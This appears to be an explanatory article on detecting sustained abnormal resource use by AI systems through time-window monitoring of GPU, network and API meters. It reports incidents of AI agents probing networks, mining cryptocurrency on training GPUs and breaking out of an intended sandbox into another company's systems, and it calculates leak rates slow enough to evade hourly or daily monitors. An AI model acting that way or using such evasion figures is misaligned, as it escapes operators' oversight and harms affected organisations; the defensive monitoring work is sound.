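# Detecting sustained abnormal resource use by AI systems with time-window monitoring

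## What is being measured, and when is a rise in use sustained?

Time-window monitoring tracks how much of a resource a computer system uses. An operator combines the readings from a usage meter over a set period and raises an alarm if the result is higher than ordinary work would explain. With AI systems, the worry is that the system, or somebody who has taken control of it, copies out data, diverts processors to other work, or floods a paid service with requests. *SoK*, Dehghantanha's (2026) survey of attacks on AI agents (language models that act through software tools), lists data exfiltration and resource abuse among attackers' goals. Data exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data, and resource abuse covers wasted computing, exhausted quotas and bills that an attacker runs up on purpose.

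Sustained abnormal use is hard to detect because ordinary work comes in bursts. When a customer downloads a large file or an engineer starts a test, resource use jumps for a minute or two. A useful rule has to allow those jumps and still catch a rise that lasts hours or days, even a small one.

### The three meters

Most large AI models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* (2025) from NVIDIA, the leading maker of these chips, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a program on the chip) was running. This measures busy time rather than work done, so a kernel that uses a small part of the chip counts the same as one that uses all of it. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* notes that the figure can also stay high during overhead. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%,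 so it can rise only a little on a chip already busy with training. Diverted processor time should be easiest to see on machines that ought to be idle.

Sampling can also leave gaps in the record. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, but NVIDIA's exporter, the software that passes readings to a monitoring system, collects them every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*. If the exporter passes on only the latest figure, the record covers at most one second in thirty. A running counter avoids this gap because subtracting one reading from the next gives the total for the time in between. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* includes such a counter, for the chip's total energy consumption, among the default readings.

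The basic measure of outbound data at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is NetworkOut. AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* defines it as the number of bytes a server sends on all its network interfaces during a period. NetworkOut doesn't distinguish data sent to a neighbouring server from egress, which is data leaving the protected network. Flow logs help to separate the two because each record covers one network flow and gives its byte count, destination address and direction (AWS, *Flow log records*). Google Cloud also offers flow logs, with a much shorter default aggregation interval.

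The third meter counts calls to a model or another paid service. Programs usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and bills for them by the token, which is a word or part of one. *Usage and Cost API*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes token counts that a customer can break down by model, workspace or API key, the credential a program presents when it makes a request. The service reports dollar costs only by the day, so token counts are better for monitoring use over shorter periods.

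| Kind of use | Meter | Interval between readings |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | GPU utilisation (NVIDIA) | 30 seconds by default |
| Outbound data, per server | NetworkOut (AWS) | 5 minutes by default, 1 minute with detailed monitoring |
| Outbound data, per flow | Flow logs (AWS) | up to 10 minutes by default, 1 minute as an option |
| Outbound data, per flow | Flow logs (Google Cloud) | 5 seconds by default |
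| Calls to a model | Token counts (Anthropic) | 1 minute, 1 hour or 1 day, as the customer chooses |

Readings also arrive late. Anthropic says token counts usually lag by about five minutes. AWS typically delivers flow logs five or ten minutes after the interval closes, depending on where the customer stores them, and doesn't guarantee a maximum delay. On the default settings, the record of a byte can arrive twenty minutes after the byte was transferred.

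### Why the size of model weights matters

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and the files are very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the developer's description of a model with publicly downloadable weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes (TB), or roughly four and a half bits per parameter. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assumes that the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 take up about 1 TB.

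Text is tiny by comparison. The same essay estimates that a short book has 70,000 words. At six bytes a word, counting the space, that is 0.42 megabytes (MB), so 1 TB would hold about 2.4 million such books. No single reader could read that much, so an account that normally receives text and suddenly receives hundreds of gigabytes has almost certainly received something else. Prompts add little to the outbound total because they travel inwards. Anthropic relies on this contrast in its own security by treating unusual outbound bandwidth as a sign of possible weight theft and limiting the rate of outbound traffic.

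The contrast weakens as traffic grows. Redwood Research cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generates around 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 GB, so the company's text output would pass 1 TB in under two days. Redwood's main uncertainty is the ratio of generated text to model size, which it expects to be least favourable for the smaller, cheaper models that developers run in great volume. An intruder could also compress the weights before sending them. Outbound volume is therefore good evidence of weight theft when measured for one account or group of servers, but much weaker evidence when measured across a popular service.

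### A running example

Suppose a group of servers holds 1 TB (1,000,000 MB) of model weights and sends out 10 MB per second on average. These figures are invented, but 1 TB is the right order of magnitude for a large model. The traffic would be heavy for text alone, so assume it also includes images, files and logs.

Each one-minute reading of the group's outbound meter is a sample, expressed here as an average rate in MB/s. A stream is the series of samples from one monitored thing, such as a server group, an account or a job. The choice of stream affects how easy a rise is to notice. An extra 4 MB/s is 40% of this group's ordinary traffic, but nobody would notice it in the traffic of a data centre that sends 1,000 MB/s, where it would be 0.4%.

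The baseline is the level and variation of use that the operator expects when nothing is wrong. The level here is the mean, 10 MB/s. The usual measure of variation is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between the samples and their mean. A stream that alternated between 6 and 14 MB/s would have a mean of 10 MB/s and a standard deviation of 4 MB/s. The samples in the example scatter irregularly, but their standard deviation is also 4 MB/s.

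The threshold is the value above which a rule counts a reading as abnormal, and the margin is the distance from the baseline mean up to the threshold. It helps to state the margin in standard deviations. With *μ* for the mean, *σ* for the standard deviation and *h* for the threshold, this is

*z* = (*h* − *μ*) / *σ*.

A threshold of 22 MB/s gives *z* = (22 − 10) / 4 = 3. If the samples follow the bell curve, also known as the normal distribution, *z* alone fixes the share of ordinary samples that land above the threshold by chance. The curve is symmetrical, with half the samples on each side of the mean, and it thins out very fast. A day has 1,440 one-minute samples, which gives these figures:

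| Threshold (MB/s) | Margin in standard deviations | Ordinary samples above it | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 15.9% | 228 a day |
| 18 | 2 | 2.3% | 33 a day |
| 22 | 3 | 0.135% | 2 a day |
| 26 | 4 | 0.003% | 1 in about 22 days |

The bell curve is a convenient approximation that does not fit network traffic exactly. With this mean and standard deviation, about six samples in a thousand would fall below zero, which is impossible for a count of bytes. Real streams also tend to have more very high readings than the curve predicts, and they show autocorrelation, meaning that a busy minute is likely to follow another busy minute. The table is best read as a first estimate, and its last row is the least reliable because it depends entirely on the far tail of the curve.

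### Three streams with the same reading

A rule can raise an alarm when use is legitimate (a false alarm) or miss a real incident. A rule that looks at one sample at a time has difficulty avoiding both errors, as three invented twelve-minute stretches from the example show. All figures are in MB/s.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
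| Two-minute burst | 7 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 19 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 5 |
| Steady small rise | 11 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 9 | 16 | 12 | 19 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| On-and-off rise | 19 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 11 | 7 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 13 |

In minute 5, all three streams read 18 MB/s. The burst is a transient spike, a rise that ends by itself within a few samples. It happens because somebody fetches a file of about 1,000 MB. In the steady rise, something adds 4 MB/s in every minute. In the on-and-off rise, something adds 8 MB/s for two minutes and then stops for two, which also averages 4 MB/s. If nobody intervened, either of these two rises would take 250,000 seconds, a little under three days, to carry out as much data as the weights contain.

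Moving the threshold does not help. At 17 MB/s, all three streams trigger an alarm in minute 5, including the harmless download, and at 22 MB/s none of them do. A low reading also does not prove that a stream is clean, since the steadily rising stream is at 9 MB/s in minute 6, below the ordinary mean. Based on the bell curve, a sample taken while an extra 4 MB/s is leaving will fall below a 22 MB/s threshold about 98% of the time.

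The way the samples behave together distinguishes the streams, so monitoring needs a window, the stretch of time over which the operator combines samples before applying a rule. A sustained rise is an increase in the general level of use that lasts through the window, even if not every sample in it is high. Requiring every sample to be high would exclude the on-and-off rise and, with this much scatter, usually the steady one too.

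Somebody has to choose how long a rise must last to count as sustained, because the samples don't show when a spike becomes a sustained rise. One way to judge a duration is by how much data could be lost in that time. At an extra 4 MB/s, an hour is a short wait, since only 14,400 MB, or 1.4% of the weights, would be lost. At an extra 100 MB/s, the same wait would be ruinous, since 36% of the weights would be lost in an hour and the whole copy in under three.

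### Abnormal does not mean unauthorised

Use is abnormal, in a statistical sense, when the readings do not fit the baseline. Whether it is unauthorised depends on permission, which cannot be determined from a byte count. Each of the three streams above has an innocent explanation. A new customer whose work adds 4 MB/s from the day the contract starts would produce the steady rise. A training job that saves copies of its progress to a remote store at intervals would produce something like the on-and-off rise. The burst could also be a theft, because 1,000 MB is tiny compared with the weights but ample for a database of passwords.

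Unauthorised use can also look normal. Somebody with a stolen API key can stay within its owner's usual volume. In the example, copying out the weights over thirty days would take an average of only 0.39 MB/s, about a tenth of the standard deviation between samples. Volume monitoring always misses use below some rate, so a fair test of a rule is how low that rate is.

To decide whether abnormal use is unauthorised, an operator needs records that link it to someone who can account for it. Flow logs give the destination address. Token counts broken down by API key indicate the caller, although Anthropic notes that use of its Workbench has no key. NVIDIA describes an option that attaches a job name to each GPU reading, so an operator can compare a busy chip with the schedule of approved work. Even with these records, someone often has to ask whether the use was legitimate. Anthropic reports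 that it had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems when it introduced bandwidth controls, which suggests that even a well-resourced developer may not start with a clear list of legitimate flows.

The distinction affects how one scores a rule. If a new customer raises the group's traffic to 14 MB/s and sets off an alarm, the rule has correctly detected a sustained rise in use. The alarm still counts as false because the use was legitimate. A better statistical test would not have prevented it, but notice of the new customer from the sales department might have.

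## What have real cases of abnormal use by AI systems looked like?

Companies reported four incidents in 2025 and 2026, ranging from a burst of under an hour to a copying campaign that ran for months. None of them published usage measurements, so the pattern of use is clearer than the amount, which is what a numerical threshold depends on. We can still ask what raised the alarm in each case, and whether an hourly or daily average would have raised it sooner.

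### Irregular use during the training of ROME

ROME is a language model that uses software tools. A team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes what happened on the training servers.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from those servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. Others looked like cryptocurrency-mining traffic, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. The team treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident and suspected a badly configured outbound rule or a break-in from outside.

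The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system records and training logs, and found that the unusual traffic coincided with specific episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code. Nobody had asked for the network activity, and the tasks did not require it. The team also found that the model had diverted GPU capacity to mining cryptocurrency.

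Matching times alone would be weak evidence. The team's software can run tens of thousands of task environments at once, so some episode is running code at almost any moment. The logs are better evidence because they recorded the model starting the calls that led to the traffic.

The team does not report any traffic figures, the number of alerts, or how many days passed before it matched the alerts to training runs. A firewall can raise an alarm over a single forbidden connection, however small, whereas a volume rule would have worked only if the extra traffic stood out from everything else the servers were sending. A rule that required an unbroken rise would have been especially likely to miss activity that stopped and started. Counting violations by training run over several days might have helped more, since it could have shown that the alerts coincided with particular runs.

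### Why a busy processor hides diverted work

GPU utilisation may not have revealed the mining either, since it has little room to rise on chips that are already busy with training. If mining displaced training, utilisation might not change at all, because a chip counts as busy whichever program it is running.

Cryptocurrency mining on a training job's processors reduces the job's output. If a job normally completes 60 training steps an hour and mining takes a tenth of the processor time, the job will complete about 54. An operator can look for this by dividing output by busy processor time and applying a time-window rule to falls in that ratio. Slow storage or a run of tasks that need longer attempts can also lower output, so a fall is a reason to check which programs are running, not proof of diversion.

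Reinforcement learning does not keep chips near full capacity all the time. *Let It Flow* reports that demand peaks just after each weight update, when many new attempts start together, then falls while a few slow attempts finish.

Some invented figures show how this affects the meters. Let each cycle have six minutes at 95% utilisation followed by four minutes at 30%, which averages 69%. The effect of mining depends on when it runs:

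| | Average utilisation | Training cycles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No mining | 69% | 6 |
| Mining fills the quiet minutes | 95% | 6 |
| Mining takes a tenth of processor time in the busy minutes | 71% | 5.6 |

In the last row, the busy phase lengthens from six minutes to about 6.7. Training output falls by 6%, while utilisation rises by less than two percentage points. An operator who watched only utilisation would probably miss this, and one who watched only output would miss mining in the quiet minutes. The window also has to cover whole cycles, because a five-minute average would swing between 43% and 95% even with no mining.

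The ROME team's software reduces idle time by temporarily reassigning GPUs from one stage of training to another when demand falls. With less idle time, utilisation has less room to rise, and diverted work is more likely to reduce training output.

### Heavy use that brought down a service at OpenAI

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in an environment that it intended to isolate from the internet. The agents misused an internal service that supplies software packages, and some later broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline, which gives these dates (times are in UTC):

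| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert for a port sweep, a search for network services that will answer | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July, late | Package service failed under sustained high-volume agent activity | Recovery work began |
| 5 July | Monitoring alert | Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 and took the service offline |
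| 6 July | Rebuilt service came online at 01:16 | Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19 July | Alert at 12:03 for unusual identity-related calls, which concern accounts and permissions | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The alert of 27 June worked. Responders found the source and saw that the agents were using the package service to pass messages to one another, but they wrongly judged the activity acceptable. A port sweep may have seemed unremarkable during a test of hacking ability, and anyone scoring the alert that day could have recorded it as a false alarm. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

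Of the four incidents, the week that followed is best suited to a windowed volume rule. OpenAI attributes the failure of 4 July to sustained high-volume activity, which an hourly or daily average of requests should reveal. But it does not publish the request rate, the normal rate or the load the service could handle. An hourly average could have raised an alarm days before the failure if use was far above normal all week, but at most a few hours before if use climbed only on the last afternoon.

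An earlier alarm would also have gone to an organisation whose staff had already looked at the run and let it continue. A second alarm on 29 or 30 June might still have been useful, because it would have shown them that the activity had not ended by itself and given them a reason to reconsider a decision they made before it was clear that the rise would persist.

Without such a rule, the only alarm was the failure of the service when use exceeded its capacity, a limit nobody had chosen for security. Responders noticed the unusual activity during the recovery and opened the security incident about twenty hours after the failure, or slightly more, assuming the reported date of the failure is also in UTC.

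The thefts from Hugging Face involved much less data than a copy of model weights would. OpenAI lists a 16 MB archive and a 731 MB file, both containing private material from a cybersecurity benchmark. If the servers in the running example sent the larger file within one minute, that minute's reading would rise by about 12 MB/s, or three standard deviations, but the hourly average would rise by only 0.2 MB/s. The archive would add less than 0.3 MB/s even to a one-minute reading, which is far too little to notice when the samples have a standard deviation of 4 MB/s. Volume rules can protect files as large as model weights but give almost no protection to small, valuable ones.

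The alert on 19 July concerned a type of call. OpenAI does not say whether the number of calls contributed to it, so we can't tell whether a monitor that counted calls over a time window would have raised an alert sooner. The alert came eleven days after the agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt service, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. At the faster rate in the running example, an extra 100 MB/s, those five and a half hours would have been long enough to copy the weights twice.

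OpenAI has since added volumetric detection to its approved network connections. It is also expanding its automated review of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it made that judgement after it knew what to look for.

### An hour of calls that cost about $50,000

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports a case described by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop without any attacker involved. The agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, which produced about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

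These totals imply at least 250 calls a minute at a little over $3 each, and the company was losing more than $800 a minute. The published summary does not include which alarm fired, who noticed, or what ended the loop. The disrupted transactions could have been the first sign, but that is a guess.

The incident looks like a burst in a month of daily totals, but like a plateau nearly an hour long in one-minute samples. Whether a rule could have caught it in time depends mainly on what the rule measures. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS's log of API calls records a request to a model within minutes, while the cost reaches the billing data a day later, so an alarm based on cost would have gone off after the loop had ended.

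An alarm on call counts would have worked much better. Suppose the agent normally makes 10 calls a minute, and the operator sets an alarm for a five-minute average above 50. Both numbers are invented. After one minute of the loop, the average would be (250 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 58, already over the threshold. If the counts arrive five minutes late, as Anthropic's token counts usually do, the alarm would come about six minutes into the loop, after the agent had spent roughly $5,000. Someone would still have to stop the agent, unless the operator had set a spending cap or an automatic stop.

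A rule that required a full hour of high use would never have triggered, because the loop ended sooner. The required duration has to reflect the cost of each minute of high use, and an hour was far too long here.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) recommends alerts for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens. Such an alert could catch an agent that suddenly starts sending the model far more text for each answer. But an agent that repeats much the same call thousands of times could keep a normal ratio, so the operator would need to monitor the number of calls too.

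### Copying spread over thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms do not allow competitors to distill Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer.

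Dividing one total by the other gives about 670 exchanges per account over the whole period. Anthropic does not give the dates of the campaigns, so we cannot calculate a daily rate. The average also hides large differences. Moonshot made over 3.4 million of the exchanges, using what Anthropic describes as hundreds of accounts. If it used 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, ten times the overall average.

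Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* describes a later allegation against Alibaba, in which Anthropic wrote to US senators about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a larger figure that Anthropic published in September, of over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The periods overlap, so the totals should not be added together.

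| Anthropic's allegation | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | about 1,150 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day from May to July | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 | about 860 |

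An office worker who uses a chatbot heavily could easily send 26 requests a day, so no sensible limit on a single account would catch that average. The figure of 860 works out to one exchange every 100 seconds around the clock, but a modest business application could produce that too. It also assumes that 3,500 accounts were active on the busiest day, though the published wording could instead mean 3,500 accounts over the whole campaign.

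The September totals suggest fairly even use. The 151 million exchanges averaged about 1.6 million a day over the 92 days from May to July, so the peak was less than twice the average. A rule for detecting sudden jumps might have flagged little, although two figures are not enough to establish the daily pattern.

The averages per account also don't measure the copying exactly, because some of the traffic may have been ordinary. Anthropic says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. According to a news report on the September findings carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed live customer conversations through Claude. Those requests would probably rise and fall with the working day like other customer traffic. The allegations are Anthropic's account of its competitors.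 Eastland, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, reported that Alibaba had no comment.

Anthropic has not said which signal first led it to any of these campaigns. It noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, but gives no start date. The letter to the senators about Alibaba is dated 10 June, so Anthropic recognised that campaign within seven weeks of 22 April.

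A time-window rule could have detected more if it had combined the right accounts. The spring campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day across its accounts, which would be conspicuous for any one customer. To calculate that total, Anthropic would first have had to group the accounts, for example by payment method. It did find shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the DeepSeek traffic. Without such links, the only combined total available is that of the whole service, and Anthropic does not publish the figures needed to tell whether 640,000 exchanges a day would stand out there.

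The MiniMax accounts also moved nearly half their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Counts for each model would show this switch, though total volume would not. Many legitimate customers also try a new model on the day it comes out, so the speed of the move is more informative if the accounts already look connected for other reasons.

### The shapes compared

A smaller incident in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closer than these to a clear example of steady misuse on a single account. Criminals stole several organisations' API keys for AI services, and one attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other targets. That is long enough to fill almost any monitoring window. Detection would have depended on how much the attacker added to the owner's normal use, and Anthropic does not give either amount.

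| Shape | Example | What raised the alarm | What a windowed rule could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | Accounting agent: over 15,000 calls in under an hour | Not reported | A large rise in call counts within minutes; with billing data, nothing until the next day |
| Steady | OpenAI's package service: high-volume use that continued after 27 June and ended in failure on 4 July | A port-sweep alert, then the failure itself | Possibly a rise before the failure, but the request rates are unknown |
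| Intermittent | ROME: irregular outbound traffic across several training runs, and GPU time diverted to mining | Firewall policy alerts | Unknown for the traffic; for the mining, a fall in training output or a rise in use during quiet minutes |
| Spread over many streams | Copying of Claude: about 26 exchanges per account per day in one campaign | Not reported | Very little on each account; a large total if the operator groups the accounts |

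## What does averaging over a fixed window reveal and hide?

The simplest way to judge samples together is to average them. Over the twelve minutes tabulated earlier, the stream with the harmless burst averages 11 MB/s, while the steady rise and the on-and-off rise both average 14 MB/s. A threshold of 13.5 MB/s on the twelve-minute average would catch both rises but not the burst, which no threshold on single samples could do. But an average doesn't show when in the window the data left.

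### Back-to-back and sliding windows

A moving average is the mean of the latest *n* samples, recalculated as time passes. NIST's *Single Moving Average*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula, here with *X*ₜ for the latest sample:

*M*ₜ = (*X*ₜ + *X*ₜ₋₁ + … + *X*ₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / *n*.

With *n* = 3, the first average of the burst stream covers minutes 1 to 3 and is (7 + 12 + 9) / 3 = 9.3 MB/s. A minute later, the window drops the 7 and adds the 13, and the average rises to 11.3 MB/s. A window that moves forward one sample at a time like this is called a sliding window.

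Back-to-back windows do not overlap, so minutes 1 to 3 give one average and minutes 4 to 6 give the next. Microsoft's *Tumbling Window (Azure Stream Analytics)* calls these "tumbling" windows. Azure Stream Analytics, a service for processing live data, also offers overlapping windows. *Hopping Window (Azure Stream Analytics)* explains that the customer sets both the window's length and the distance it moves each time. Moving it by its full length gives back-to-back windows, and moving it by one sample gives a sliding window.

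Back-to-back windows need less calculation than sliding windows, but their results depend on where the boundaries fall. In the burst stream, minutes 4 to 6 contain both high readings and average 16.7 MB/s. Starting the windows at minute 3 would put the two readings in separate windows and lower the highest average to 13.3 MB/s. A sliding window produces the 16.7 MB/s average whatever its starting point, because one of its positions covers minutes 4 to 6.

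### Why a longer window allows a smaller margin

In an average of many samples, high readings partly cancel low ones. The size of the effect follows from the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the samples are independent, so that one reading gives no clue to the next, their variances add. The sum of *n* samples then has variance *nσ*² and standard deviation *σ*√*n*. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean also divides its standard deviation by *n*:

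standard deviation of the mean = *σ*√*n* / *n* = *σ* / √*n*.

Averaging 100 samples therefore cuts the noise by a factor of ten. *Moving Average Filters*, a textbook chapter on signal processing, gives the same figure and adds that no other linear filter removes more random noise without also blurring sudden changes more.

In the running example, one-minute samples have a standard deviation of 4 MB/s. Suppose the operator raises an alarm when an average is four of its own standard deviations above the baseline mean of 10 MB/s:

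| Window | Samples | Standard deviation of the average (MB/s) | Margin (MB/s) | Threshold (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 | 4 | 16 | 26 |
| One hour | 60 | 0.52 | 2.07 | 12.07 |
| One day | 1,440 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 10.42 |

The hourly rule can detect a rise about an eighth as large as the one-minute rule needs, and the daily rule can detect one about a fortieth as large. Both also raise fewer false alarms because there are fewer windows to test. On the bell curve, about one window in 31,600 lands more than four standard deviations above the mean by chance, so one-minute windows produce a false alarm about every 22 days and back-to-back hourly windows about every 3.6 years. Both rates are rough, although averages of many independent samples follow the curve more closely than single samples do.

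Sliding the hourly window forward each minute causes more false alarms than using back-to-back hours. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2019), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables*, show that two sliding sums taken *k* steps apart have a correlation of 1 − *k*/*L*, where *L* is the number of samples in the window. Hourly averages taken a minute apart share 59 of their 60 samples and have a correlation of 0.98, so sixty of them are far from sixty independent tests. Even so, their formula for the chance of crossing a threshold implies roughly eleven times as many false alarms, or one about every four months. Raising the hourly margin to about 2.4 MB/s would restore the original rate.

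A sliding window needs that small increase, but it is better at detecting rises that straddle the boundary between back-to-back windows. Suppose an extra 3 MB/s leaks out for exactly one hour. If the hour matches a back-to-back window, the chance of an alarm is about 96%. If the leak starts at half past, each window contains only half of it, and the chance falls to about 25%. A sliding window still has a chance of nearly 90% or better, even with the higher margin.

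### An average measures volume, not duration

If somebody sends an extra 100 MB/s for two minutes, the extra traffic totals 12 GB. If those two minutes fall within a single hourly window, they raise its average by 100 × 2 / 60 = 3.3 MB/s. This is well over the margin of 2.07 MB/s, so the hourly rule raises an alarm even though the increase was brief. The daily average rises by 0.14 MB/s, a third of its margin, so the daily rule probably doesn't raise an alarm.

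An extra 3.3 MB/s throughout the hour would have moved the same amount of data and given the same hourly average. NIST's *What are Moving Average or Smoothing Techniques?* points out that an average weighs all its observations equally. The result therefore doesn't depend on the order of the samples, or on whether the same total excess came in two of them or in all sixty. This helps detect use that stops and starts, because intermittent use raises the average as much as steady use of the same total. It also means that a long window alone can't establish that a rise was sustained.

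Ignoring noise, a sliding average reaches its threshold once the extra data sent within the window equals the margin times the window length. That is about 7.4 GB for the hourly rule (2.07 MB/s × 3,600 seconds) and about 36 GB for the daily rule. An extra 100 MB/s reaches the hourly limit in about 75 seconds, and an extra 4 MB/s in about 31 minutes.

The one-minute rule allows only about 1 GB, so it is the strictest of the three on short bursts. The daily rule is the strictest on slow leaks but the most lenient on bursts, so a longer window doesn't make a rule more sensitive in every respect.

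An average over a fixed window responds to total volume, so a short, severe burst can push it over a threshold. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives an example of a service whose reliability target, or service level objective (SLO), allows 0.1% of requests to fail. An alert fires when the average failure rate over the past 36 hours exceeds that level. In a total outage, it fires after 2 minutes and 10 seconds, which is 0.1% of 36 hours. Google lists as an advantage of the long window that the error rate must be sustained for longer. This is true of moderate failure rates, but a total outage triggers the alert too quickly to count as sustained.

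The same alert keeps firing for about 36 hours because the failed requests stay in the window. In the running example, the two-minute burst would typically keep a sliding hourly average above its threshold for nearly an hour after the transfer ended. Someone who responds halfway through that hour cannot tell from the average whether data is still leaving. The next section explains how duration rules and a second, shorter window deal with this problem.

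### What the median ignores

An operator who wants to ignore short spikes can use the median, the middle value when the samples are sorted. The twelve-minute median is 10.5 MB/s for the burst stream, 14 MB/s for the steady rise, and 14.5 MB/s for the on-and-off rise.

The median depends on how many samples are high and hardly at all on how high they are. Two very high readings in an hour move the median one place up the sorted list of samples, which raises it by about 0.2 MB/s in the running example, whether those readings are 100 MB/s or 10,000 MB/s above normal. The operator wants this behavior when the high readings come from a harmless download.

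Relying on the hourly median is dangerous when a theft is fast. The median of 60 independent, normally distributed samples varies about 25% more than their mean, so an alarm at four standard deviations needs a margin of about 2.6 MB/s. The median has an even chance of rising that far only once high readings fill about 20 minutes of the hour. At an extra 100 MB/s, a thief could remove 114 GB, or 11% of the weights, in 19 minutes, and the median would more likely than not still be below its threshold. The mean over a sliding one-hour window would cross its own threshold in the second minute.

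The median is therefore suited to detecting a change in the general level of use, alongside a rule that measures volume. On its own, it would miss large, short transfers.

### How long a steady leak can go unnoticed

An average can also miss a leak that never stops, if the rate is low enough. With back-to-back hourly windows and a threshold of 12.07 MB/s, a leak that starts at the beginning of an hour and adds a constant *r* MB/s raises the mean of the hourly averages from 10 to 10 + *r* MB/s. The threshold is then 4 − *r* / 0.516 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of an alarm in any one hour is the share of the bell curve that lies beyond the threshold.

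The mean number of readings before an alarm is the average run length. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to monitoring with control charts, gives it as one divided by the chance of an alarm at each reading. With hourly readings, that is also the mean wait in hours:

| Extra rate (MB/s) | Compared with the margin | Chance of alarm each hour | Mean wait | Mean loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
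| 100 | 48 times | almost 100% | 1 hour | 360 GB |
| 4 | about twice | 99.99% | 1 hour | 14 GB |
| 2.07 | equal | 50% | 2 hours | 15 GB |
| 1.03 | half | 2.3% | 44 hours | 163 GB |
| 0.52 | a quarter | 0.135% | 741 hours | the full 1 TB has gone after 538 hours |

Reducing the leak from the full margin to half of it multiplies the wait for an alarm by 22 and the data lost before the alarm by 11. At half the margin, copying the full terabyte of weights would take 269 hours, and the thief would have only about a 0.2% chance of finishing before any alarm. At a quarter of the margin, copying would take 538 hours, but the chance that every hourly average stays below the threshold rises to about 48%.

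Individual waits vary widely around the mean. At half the margin, one leak in ten would run for more than 100 hours and remove over 370 GB before the first alarm. Random scatter makes monitoring difficult, but this leak is caught only because an occasional high hour pushes the average over the threshold. Without scatter, a rise just under the threshold can go undetected indefinitely. In Google's example, an hourly alert fires at 36 times the sustainable failure rate. A constant 35 times that rate never triggers the alert, yet uses up a month's allowance of failures in 20.5 hours.

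A back-to-back window produces no result until it closes, so the operator loses 360 GB to the fastest leak in the table (100 MB/s) before the hour ends. A sliding window would raise the alarm in the second minute, after about 12 GB. Any delay in delivering the readings would add to both figures.

Daily averages detect slow leaks much sooner than hourly ones. At 0.52 MB/s, the hourly rule takes a month on average to raise an alarm, while a rule using back-to-back daily windows has an 82% chance of raising one each day. The daily rule's mean wait is 29 hours, with a mean loss of about 55 GB. Even if the weights were copied over thirty days, at 0.39 MB/s, it would raise an alarm after 2.7 days on average, when 9% of them had been copied. A running total is another way to keep evidence that separate hourly averages discard at the end of each hour.

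### When busy minutes come in runs

These results for the hourly and daily rules assume independent samples. With autocorrelation, high readings come in runs and do not cancel as readily.

If the autocorrelation fades quickly, it makes the average only moderately noisier. Suppose neighbouring minutes have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further minute of separation. The hourly average is then about as steady as one based on 20 independent samples instead of 60, and its margin grows from 2.07 to about 3.5 MB/s. Once the window is much longer than the runs of busy minutes, quadrupling its length still halves the noise.

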